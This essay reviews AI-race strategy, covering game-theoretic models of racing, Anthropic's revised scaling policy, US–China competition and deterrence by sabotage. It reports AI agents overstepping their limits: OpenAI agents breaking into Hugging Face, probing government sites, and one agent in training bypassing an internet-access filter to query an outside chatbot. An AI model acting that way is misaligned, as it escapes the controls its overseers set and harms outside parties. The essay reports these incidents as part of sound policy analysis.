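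With these payoffs, building is always best if the chance of disaster is below 45%, and holding back is always best if it is above 90%. Between the two, each player's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If both believed the chance was 50%, they could both keep holding back without a treaty, because neither would gain by building alone. But they could just as easily both build, because each expected the other to.

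Restraint is fragile in that middle range. When the danger is 50%, a player should build if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that its rival will. A developer could believe that its product might destroy the world and expect its rival to hold back, yet still have enough doubt about the rival to justify going ahead.

The result also depends on how bad it is to come second. In Grace's numbers, a player that holds back while its rival builds successfully loses 10, the same as in a disaster, which corresponds to an enmity of 1. If it lost only 2, building in response to the rival would make sense only if the chance of disaster were below 50%, rather than below 90%. People who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction will therefore race at a much higher risk of disaster than people who think it would be less bad.

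In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reject the view, often held by proponents of racing, that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think racing might be warranted against an opponent who is certain to race, but they find such certainty implausible and think each side can influence what the other does. Their position corresponds to the middle range of Grace's game.

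In a 2023 essay for Time, Grace argued that the comparison with weapons fails because the winner of the race may be the AI. She compared developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. They could all get across by walking carefully, but one decides to sprint because someone else might sprint first and he trusts his own footing more than theirs.

This is more consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model than it seems. In their model, too, a disaster ruins the winner. But their teams have to build something and can make it safer by going slower, while players in Grace's simplest games can't make building any safer and can only decide whether to build. Which model fits better depends on whether going slower would make AI safer. The size of a developer's lead matters a great deal if an extra year would let it solve the problem, but a lead of a few months matters very little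 if nobody is close to a solution.

Grace also tried more complicated models, in which players divide their effort between safety and speed. In one case, a player does best to put all its effort into safety, even though its rival puts none into safety and the player then has no chance of finishing first. The other assumptions also seem to favor racing, since unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom and the rival is a little more likely than the player to misuse a victory. Safety is still the better choice because half of the player's safety work also makes the rival's AI safer, so the result depends heavily on the rival using the research. Grace says her models probably aren't very good, and claims only that it is far from obvious whether to go faster or slower.

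She is arguing about what would be rational, not predicting that developers will slow down. They may think the danger is far below 45%. The people who decide may also face different payoffs from everyone else, as Grace pointed out in Time. Whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most of us, but it matters a lot to researchers and investors who want fame or money. In *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026), she imagines rival cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates because each fears that the others will get the treasure first, though their hurry is no evidence about what is inside the horses.

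### Anthropic makes its promise conditional

Anthropic's safety policy is a direct test of these ideas. The original version implied that the company would pause training if it couldn't put the required safety measures in place in time, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The promise didn't mention competitors. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced it with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026).

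This is close to the rule that Armstrong and colleagues derived, in which a developer can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic gives a similar explanation, calling the problem one of collective action. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looks likely enough to prepare for.

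Anthropic's new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much safety Anthropic believes is lost to competition. They differ little for AI that could help people with basic scientific training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, where Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation for the industry. For AI that could help experts make new and much worse weapons, it recommends that developers secure their models even against well-resourced attackers. For itself, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones, over a wider range of uses, and advice for policymakers.

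The difference between what Anthropic thinks developers should do and what it promises to do itself is greatest for AI that could automate much of AI research. It thinks developers of such AI should be able to make a strong argument that neither states nor their own employees could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and that the models haven't acquired dangerous goals. Anthropic itself promises ambitious security research, thorough records of its internal AI development, and systematic tests of its models' behaviour. It says it can't, on its own, guarantee the safety of AI this advanced. Part of the reason is technical, since nobody yet knows how to give such guarantees. But competition may also explain why the company promises least where precautions would be most expensive.

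Competition may not be the only reason for the change. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports a second justification. Under the old policy, announcing that a model had reached a higher capability level would have triggered very burdensome measures or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to announce it. If the company was tempted to understate its models' abilities, a softer promise could lead it to report risks more honestly. Armstrong and colleagues' model does not include this possible safety benefit.

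People also disagree about how much changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who had pushed for the new version, points out that Anthropic had always said it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. The post accepts that people could easily get the impression of a binding promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. A commenter on the LessWrong version replied that if the promise had always been conditional, the policy could have said so. The commenter seems right that outsiders had reason to rely on the promise. A promise to pause that holds only when rivals are far behind is much less useful to anyone who expects a close race.

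The condition could also help bring about an agreement. Version 3.0 includes commitments that apply when Anthropic can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, and Version 3.4, which took effect in July, still has an appendix on competitors. In the middle range of Grace's game, "I will if you will" is a sensible offer, but it only works if somebody else makes a matching offer and each can check that the other is complying.

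### OpenAI pauses without a clear lead

OpenAI's behaviour after its agents broke into Hugging Face fits the model less well. In August 2026 the company announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). It kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August (*Path to Astra*, OpenAI, September 2026).

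OpenAI paused training again in September, after an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and questioned an outside chatbot. This time it also paused the rest of its training and testing of its most capable models, along with other work in which they used tools, according to *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, September 2026). It shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

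OpenAI didn't have a comfortable lead when it did this. In early September, Artificial Analysis's comparison of AI models, *Announcing the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v4.3*, ranked the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic level, and Anthropic was ahead by the end of the month. If the gap is close to zero, Armstrong and colleagues' rule implies that the leader should take almost no precautions, and a company that wants to overtake it certainly shouldn't stop. The index is an imperfect measure of the gap because it leaves out unreleased models. Even so, OpenAI is very unlikely to have felt safe from its rivals.

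The pauses fit Grace's argument better. A company that has just seen its own agents attack another company may raise its estimate of the danger, and in her game a higher estimate can be enough to make holding back the better choice. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after discovering failures of its own. If both companies learned at about the same time that their systems were more dangerous than they had thought, each also had more reason to expect the other to be careful.

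OpenAI may also have had less encouraging reasons to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. It faced a lawsuit from California, and another incident would have hurt it far more than it hurt its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues' model leaves out this kind of private harm, because it assumes a disaster ruins everyone equally. An agent that ignores its limits is also hard to sell to a bank or a hospital, so OpenAI may have shelved the model partly because the product wasn't good enough. If so, it would be a mistake to expect the same restraint with a system that behaves well in tests but might still be dangerous.

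The length of a pause matters too, because two weeks barely sets a developer back, even in a close race. The September pause is a better test of race incentives. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (September 2026). If OpenAI waits for months while Anthropic and Google release better models, race incentives are weaker than many strategists think. If it settles for whatever safeguards it can finish before its customers leave, those incentives are about as strong as the model suggests. Stafford and colleagues' warning also applies here, since a partial fix could be just enough to get GPT-6.1 Astra released.

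### Amodei's proposal and the replies

On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on how fast to go, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that Amodei was right (ANI, *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...*, September 2026).

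Mark Zuckerberg was less receptive, implying that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns (*Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, ETV Bharat, September 2026). He seems to suggest that each company can be trusted to hold back a dangerous model by itself, which would leave little need to coordinate. But a company that delays one model for its own reasons gives its rivals no assurance that it will hold back the next dangerous one.

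The companies' promises follow the pattern that race incentives would produce. Letting evaluators in barely slows a company, so it can go first. Slowing down would lose it much more ground, so each company wants the others to slow down with it. Ten days after the essay appeared, Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5. A company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down might do this while waiting for an agreement, as might one that never intended to slow down, so the release alone is not enough to support a charge of hypocrisy. We would learn more if a rival offered a pause that others could verify and Anthropic had to accept or refuse.

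Evaluators inside the companies could make that kind of offer possible. In Grace's game, when the danger is 50%, a player should hold back only if it is at least 80% sure that its rival is doing so. A company's own word may not make its rival that sure, but a report from evaluators who could see its training runs might, if it confirmed that training had stopped. The evaluators would have to be careful about what else they reported. If they also revealed that the two companies' unreleased models were almost equally capable, they would give both companies a reason to cut corners, on Armstrong and colleagues' account.

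## Whether the United States and China are racing to AGI, and whether either should

An agreement between American AI companies would not bind Chinese ones. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. Zilan Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* responds to that remark by asking how large a lead would be enough. The answer depends on what China is trying to do and how a lead would help, and each needs separate evidence. China may not be racing, and even if it is, the United States could be wrong to join in.

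"Race" also needs a narrower meaning than usual. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a country races to AGI if it makes its decisions about advanced AI mainly to get there first. A country that subsidises its AI companies, wants them to win customers abroad and hopes to have AGI one day is competing, but not racing in this sense.

### What the Chinese government is paying for

China's main AI policy focuses on using AI rather than inventing more powerful kinds. The "AI+" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, according to Minval Politika's *Гонка ИИ выходит из-под контроля*, which relays a Foreign Policy article. It is unclear what the percentages measure, but China could probably reach them with models far short of AGI. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) likewise describes officials who want AI throughout the economy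 in forms they can monitor and steer.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, includes a commitment to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". This is the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document, according to Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*. Trivium thinks the word "explore" may mean that Beijing isn't convinced that scaling up current methods is the only route. AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* takes the short, careful wording as a sign that the government cares more about nearer-term applications.

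*China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* points out that the commitment takes up less than half a sentence in a 140-page document. A commenter on the LessWrong version objected that the Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and is better translated as "general-purpose AI". The reply was that the 2017 document wasn't a five-year plan, and that five-year plans set the priorities that officials' promotions usually depend on. So the phrase may matter more than its length suggests, but it is weak evidence that China has started a crash programme.

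A crash programme would probably gather chips and researchers under one authority, and there is no public sign that China is doing this. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's rhetoric nor the evidence on investment and concentration of resources pointed to a race. VOA's *US and China take different paths on super intelligence regulation* reports that guidelines from October 2026 call for less "speculative or duplicative" investment. Officials could use that as a reason to pool computing power, but the guidelines only set a direction, and they also call for emergency systems to keep AI under control.

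Most Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) explains this as a commercial strategy in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think open weights would be unlikely in a real race. That seems right for the leading developer, but one that is behind gives away much less by publishing. Open weights are therefore weaker evidence that China isn't racing than they would be for the United States.

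Spending is better evidence, though the figures are poor. *China's accelerated rise in AI power and global competition* reports a Bank of America projection of 600 to 700 billion yuan (very roughly $85–100 billion) in Chinese AI capital spending for 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion that year and planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). Although not all of that is for AI, the four American companies still outspent the whole of China several times over, which we wouldn't expect if Beijing were determined to finish first. But the Chinese government may have supplied more than half of China's total (up to 400 billion yuan), so it could redirect a lot of money if it changed its mind.

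### The case that China is racing, or could start

Some analysts, however, think China is pursuing AGI. Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* describes AGI as a top-priority project within the Communist Party's increasingly centralised planning of technology, citing the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with support from the city and the science ministry. *Wuhan’s AI Development*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, goes further, stating that the United States and China are in a race to build AGI. It says that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, other companies, institutes and the national government all aim to build AGI.

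This is good evidence that important people in China want AGI, but weaker evidence that they are hurrying to get it before the United States does. If they were hurrying, they would be willing to give up other things for speed.

Some Chinese developers do seem to be hurrying. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese companies talk less about AGI than American ones, but names the heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba as exceptions. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap with the US in AI that improves itself. In November, jacquesthibs (2026) added in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. If he is right, they are pursuing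 the technology that could start an intelligence explosion (AI improving AI, faster and faster) without sharing the American belief that whoever gets there first might rule the world.

Official opinion also varies. Xi Jinping has called faster AI development a strategic question for China, according to Yu's *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026) in the Party journal Qiushi. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, rejected Western calls to slow down, according to 72news.ru's *Китайские эксперты отвергли призывы Запада замедлить развитие ИИ* (2026). He would restrict only systems that can change their own goals or exceed the limits their designers set. But Qiushi also warned in November, without calling for a slowdown, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), the Chinese Academy of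 Sciences researcher Zeng Yi argued for putting safety before superintelligence.

The most worrying possibility is that China isn't racing now but could start quickly. A commenter on *Comprehensive up to date resources on the Chinese Communist* argued that new Chinese hardware could let the country match the computing power of the huge Abilene data centre in Texas at short notice, within 2026. The same page supports the sceptics' view of the government's intentions, since there is no clear evidence that senior officials expect AGI soon. China is probably not racing to superintelligence today, but a strategist would be unwise to make plans that fail if it starts next year.

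The US government doesn't fit the definition perfectly either. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in the title, but private companies decide what to build, and they come closer to racing than either state. The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) draws the same contrast between American companies and China's longer-term development goals.

### A lead of a few months

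The best Chinese models, such as Kimi K3, Qwen 3.8 Max and GLM-5.3, were only a few months behind the leading American ones in the autumn of 2026, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI reported by Minval Politika. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model 58 points on its index (*Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, September 2026). Xiaomi says its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, the highest-scoring Chinese model with open weights, scored 46.3 (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, September 2026). Nobody knows how to convert that gap of about 12 points into months, and neither score covers unreleased models.

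Washington has tried to keep China behind by restricting its access to advanced chips since October 2022. The controls grew until April 2025, when the government banned even the H20, which Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier rules (Cairo Review, *A Costly Illusion of Control*). The government has since relaxed the controls repeatedly. It now lets Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200 under certain conditions, which Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, take as a sign that it hasn't consistently been racing. Despite this permission, Nvidia's forecast in August 2026 assumed no data-centre revenue from China, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA’s AI Empire Crushes Q2 Estimates As Data Center Demand Soars* (August 2026).

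Would China overtake the United States if American developers slowed down for a while? Qian goes through the advantages that people usually credit it with and finds most of them irrelevant over so short a period:

- *Talent.* A few famous researchers have gone home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers pay roughly an eighth as much.
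- *Electricity.* China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and electricity can't replace missing chips.
- *Data.* Developers in both countries train mostly on the same internet, of which only about 1.1% is in Chinese. Recent progress depends more on specialised training data, and China's industry for producing it is at an early stage.

A lack of chips and memory holds China back. If Qian is right, a change in the export rules is better evidence of how long the United States could safely pause than anything in the Five-Year Plan. The analysis is less reassuring about stolen models, because a rival that steals a model can skip most of the research, though it still needs enough chips to run the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies reach only level two or three on a five-level security scale, while stopping the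 most capable states would require level five.

### Could AI let one country dominate the rest?

The argument for racing is easier to judge in parts. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, separates four claims:

1. AI could give a superpower a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all its rivals.
2. It would be good if the United States were the one to have it.
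3. The United States can get it soon enough to justify the cost.
4. Trying to get it is the best policy even after rivals react.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei make the most persuasive case for these claims. Once AI can do AI research, a small lead may grow very fast, because the leading country has better AI to work on the next version. It could turn its lead into economic and then military superiority. A dictatorship with that superiority might make its rule permanent and worldwide, which would be an existential catastrophe. On this view, somebody will build AI this powerful, so it matters a great deal who does. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei proposes that a coalition of democracies gain this superiority first and then offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

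The first claim depends on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI that advances through numbered levels. Level 30 might well dominate level 15, but it doesn't follow that any level dominates the one just below it. Dan Wang, a writer quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese developers to follow closely behind any American superintelligence. He points out that the United States couldn't keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb either.

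Nuclear weapons are a further obstacle to domination, because a country that can still destroy its rival's cities isn't fully at its rival's mercy. The rival would have to disable almost all of the country's warheads at once. Some analysts fear that advanced AI could find hidden submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile defence that lets nothing through. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon doubts this. He argues that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, a state can keep its launch systems off any network that an attacker could reach. If an attack missed even a few dozen warheads, the victim could still retaliate.

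Fearon's doubt is a good reason not to assume that AGI would bring world domination. It is less convincing for superintelligence, because we can't list the methods that something far cleverer than us might find. Rendall and colleagues compare our position to that of gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Even if Fearon is right, war would still be a danger, because a government that wrongly fears for its deterrent may be quick to fire in a crisis.

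An intelligence explosion is the best reply to the sceptics, since it could turn a lead of months into one of many levels. But people would also be most likely to lose control of their AI during the explosion, and a country has a decisive advantage only if it, and not its AI, is in charge at the end. A faster explosion would therefore produce a larger lead but weaken the grounds for saying that the lead belongs to the country rather than to its AI. As Mateusz notes, someone who thinks domination is impossible can still fear extinction, because an AI might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to bring it intact under US control.

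### Whose dominance, and whether it is within reach

The second claim seems plausible if the choice is between the American and Chinese governments as they are today. Many people would prefer the one that holds free elections. But power on this scale would change the government that held it. Rendall and colleagues accept Aschenbrenner's fear of lasting totalitarian rule and add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. Courts and voters might be unable to restrain a president who commanded a superintelligence.

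For existential risk, the comparison that matters is usually between racing and not racing, because the United States can't simply choose to dominate. Racing raises its chance of coming first, but also everyone's chance of losing control. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's victory. Someone who agrees should accept some extra chance of Chinese dominance in return for a lower chance of extinction, though how much depends on how permanent and terrible that dominance would be.

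The evidence above on feasibility is mixed. The United States would be the favourite to reach AGI first, but turning this into domination is much harder, because it would have to widen its lead faster than China could copy, steal or sabotage its work. Mateusz also points to Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States failed to impose its will on far weaker opponents. These wars are good evidence, at least for a country that cares how many lives its victory takes. North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal is a more extreme but weaker example. Its few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have violently turned away visitors, but no government has badly wanted the island.

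### Whether racing is the best policy

Even if the first three claims are true, racing might be a bad idea if it makes the rival race too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the choice in three payoff tables, which the next table combines. The first column of numbers shows the payoffs as supporters of racing see them. The second lowers the value of both sides racing because of the risk of catastrophe, and the third also lowers the value of winning because domination is uncertain.

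| What the two sides do | Supporters' view | Counting the danger | Also doubting domination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| You race, the rival holds back | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| You hold back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |

In the first two columns, racing is better for you whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that this no longer holds in the last column, because racing against a rival that holds back gains you nothing. Strictly, though, racing still never leaves you worse off in that column if the rival's decision is fixed. If the rival holds back, you get 3 whether or not you race, and if the rival races, you get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back.

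Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore needs the claim that your decision affects the rival's. Suppose the rival is certain to race if you do, which gives you 1. If you hold back, you get 3 if the rival does the same and 0 if it doesn't. Holding back is then better if it leaves more than a one-in-three chance that the rival holds back too. The exact fraction means little, since they intend only the order of the payoffs to count, but the example shows that whether China is racing today matters less than how its behaviour would change in response to America's.

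There is little evidence on whether China would match American restraint. The two countries' leaders agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). After meeting Xi again in November, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports, though China's own record of the meeting adds little detail. Gao Wen's remarks suggest that Beijing wouldn't slow down just because Americans asked it to. But his exception for systems that change their own goals covers much of what existential-risk strategists would most want a treaty to cover. It would be rash to count on China matching American restraint, and at least as rash to rule it out.

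Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of racing into three kinds. The first is that a country's rival overtakes it. At most one country can win, and racing gives the rival a reason to try harder.

The second danger is war. States can't count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments may each believe they would win. One may have already lost control of its systems to a hidden cyberattack before the fighting starts. Shorter decision times could also tempt a weaker power to let machines decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent. Taiwan adds to these dangers because it produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. The Cairo Review's essay warns that Beijing might act against Taiwan if it believed that American companies were close to AGI with chips made there. Rendall and colleagues accept that a preventive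 war is hard to imagine while politicians think superintelligence is science fiction, and that attacking a nuclear power would be extremely dangerous. Both restraints would weaken if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

The third danger is loss of control, which past arms races lacked. A country could beat its rival and still lose control of its own AI. A race leaves less time for safety research and encourages secrecy, which makes it harder for the two countries to share what they learn about controlling AI. It also makes some safety work less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that tests showing a model to be dangerous are of little help if competition keeps the developer from stopping.

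### What a lead would buy

Aschenbrenner's answer to the third danger is a large lead, which would let a country stop at the critical moment. He proposes that the United States "cash in" part of its lead to work on alignment during the intelligence explosion, then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime. A country level with its rival could do neither. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, in which a larger lead allows more caution. Amodei wants the largest possible lead over China for the same reason, although in 2017 he warned that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

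The argument for saving a slowdown until AGI is close is stronger than its critics sometimes allow, because extra time may be more useful then than now. Researchers could study the dangerous systems themselves, instead of weaker ones that may behave differently, and they would have much better AI to help. A slowdown today would use up time when there is less to study.

But a country that gets its lead by going faster also has less time before AGI arrives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at its present pace the United States would reach AGI in 24 months, six months ahead of China. If it raced, it would get there in 12 months, nine months ahead. Racing would lengthen its lead by three months but shorten the time before AGI by 12. That is worthwhile only if a month of lead is worth more than four earlier months. It might be, but supporters of racing need to argue for it. Measures that hold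 China back without speeding up the United States, such as chip controls, look much better by this calculation, although they may anger China and make an agreement harder.

The country also has to use its lead to slow down when the time comes. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. From the range of policies meant to slow China's progress, Qian infers that the unstated answer is "the larger, the better". A government that thinks this way will find a reason not to slow down, whether its lead is six months or 12. Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. To be believed, a developer or government could say in advance how large a lead would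 be enough for it to slow down and which test results would make it do so.

The lead over China may also be the wrong one to measure. A lead of a few months would have been several times longer than the pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic took in the summer of 2026. When either company pauses, it mainly risks falling behind the other, and a larger national lead doesn't reduce that risk unless American companies slow down together. The existing lead might already be enough for a joint pause of a month or two, so a strategist who accepts Aschenbrenner's argument has good reason to work on coordination inside the United States before trying to widen the lead.

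Finally, Aschenbrenner's plan works only if China watches the United States approach superintelligence without attacking, and then accepts whatever safety regime Washington proposes.

### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that great powers, including China, will sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence alone, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by destroying data centres. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy. If each side expects sabotage, neither has much reason to race. They think MAIM is already the default, and that governments should make it more stable.

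In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney breaks the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. The percentages are his own estimates, and each assumes the previous claims are true.

| Claim | Delaney's credence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China expects an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% | It may trust its nuclear weapons or not believe in superintelligence |
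| China responds with sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | It may fear retaliation or count on catching up |
| The United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% | It may think China is bluffing or move its data centres underground |

Together these give about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, holds back American AI in this way. This is far from the default outcome, but it is still much too likely to ignore.

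The evidence on China's aims bears on the first claim. If Chinese leaders want AI for their factories and don't expect superintelligence, they have no reason to start a confrontation over it. Lowering the first figure to 40% and keeping the others would reduce the total to about 14%. But the leaders' views could change quickly. The November warning in Qiushi shows that at least some people close to the Party take an intelligence explosion seriously, and seeing one happen in the United States would persuade many more.

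The lack of a clear line also weakens the second claim. A nuclear strike is a definite event, but a developer can add chips and automate its research gradually, so that China never has an obvious moment to act. Delaney answers that vague threats can also deter, and that China could show its limits by starting with small attacks. On the third claim, he thinks the United States might well prefer a negotiated slowdown to a war, especially if China offered to limit its own AI too. Pride could discourage the United States from agreeing, but an American president could present the slowdown as a safety measure.

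Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also worry that deterrence could only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms and cheaper chips would eventually let developers do without large data centres that a rival can find and attack. They also worry that if defences against cyberattack became very good, missiles would be the only threat left, and one false report about what was running in a data centre could then start a nuclear war. They don't reject deterrence outright, because racing could lead to nuclear war as well, but they prefer agreements that each side can verify.

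### Which findings should change a safety strategy

Much of what people argue about under the heading of the AI race would leave a sensible safety strategy as it is. If China missed its 70% target, or built another hundred power stations, or briefly had the best model on some benchmark, an alignment researcher would have no reason to change her work. The correct translation of one phrase in the Five-Year Plan hardly matters either. Other findings would change decisions:

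| Finding | What it should change |
|---|---|
| China starts a centralised project to build superintelligence | Less reliance on slowing down alone, and more urgent work on a treaty with inspections |
| China would accept inspectors if the United States did | Much more effort on a treaty and less on keeping a lead |
| China obtains advanced chips in large numbers | Shorter limits on how long the United States could pause alone |
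| American companies would pause together | Use of the existing lead before any attempt to widen it |
| A rival can steal the best models at will | Less trust in any plan that depends on a lead |

Some work is worth doing whatever the answers to these questions are. Delaney lists research on verification, technical research on alignment, and efforts to make the US government more aware of the risks. Verification is a particularly safe choice because a treaty requires it, a deterrence regime can't last without it, and a country that plans to use up its lead needs to know how much is left. A funder who supports these three things needs only a fairly rough idea of what Beijing wants.

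She has to take a side on computer security. If a lead gives more time for safety work, AI companies should reach level five as soon as possible, so that nobody can steal the lead. If mutual sabotage keeps the peace, Delaney suggests that companies should deliberately stop short of level five, so that rivals can see what they are doing and disrupt it without missiles, and should build their data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

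## How talk of a race affects safety policy

A strategist who wants the United States to stay ahead so that developers have time for safety work may end up wanting the lead for its own sake. People fear this will happen to existential-risk researchers who turn their attention to China. Critics also charge that companies use the rivalry to defeat safety laws, whatever they think about extinction. The two charges need different evidence, because a lobbyist's cynical use of China does not show that a safety researcher has changed her aims.

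### Caution and competition

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), saw early how the aim of winning could come to dominate. His essay *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), on his blog Cold Takes, contrasted two ways of thinking about AI that could automate scientific research.

In the *caution* frame, the danger lies in how such AI arrives. The worst outcome is misaligned AI that pursues its own objectives. The next worst is what Karnofsky calls adversarial technological maturity, in which rival countries have AI systems that can copy themselves without limit, and each expands or attacks as fast as it can because it fears the others. A better outcome would be for countries to negotiate rules, and the best would be for them to put off irreversible steps while people decided what future they wanted.

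In the *competition* frame, what matters most is who gets the technology first, because that government and those companies will make the crucial decisions. The two frames often recommend opposite actions:

| | Caution | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI | Discourage governments and investors from pouring money in | Attract more of it to less authoritarian countries |
| AI companies | Persuade them to think hard before publishing or scaling up their work | Speed up the ones whose leaders seem wise |
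| Foreign relations | Build trust and resist hawkish moves | Often treat the rival as an adversary |

Karnofsky expected people to overrate competition for poor reasons. In his view, helping good guys beat bad guys is more exciting than avoiding a disaster nobody intends, and people are too confident that they know who the good guys are. They can also get rich by speeding up a favoured company. And a hostile country is easier to fear than misaligned AI, which sounds like science fiction.

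These points are reasons to be suspicious of arguments for competition, but they don't refute those arguments. Karnofsky takes both the caution and competition frames seriously. He also notes that a cautious person might want to move fast now, so that one country gets far enough ahead to take its time later. Aschenbrenner later made roughly this argument.

The case for competition depends a lot on how hard alignment is. Karnofsky cites an informal survey of people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents put the chance that alignment problems will drastically worsen the future below 5%, and others put it above 95%. Someone near the bottom of that range can favour competition without having changed her aims, because she thinks the main danger is who controls AI.

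### How companies have used the rivalry

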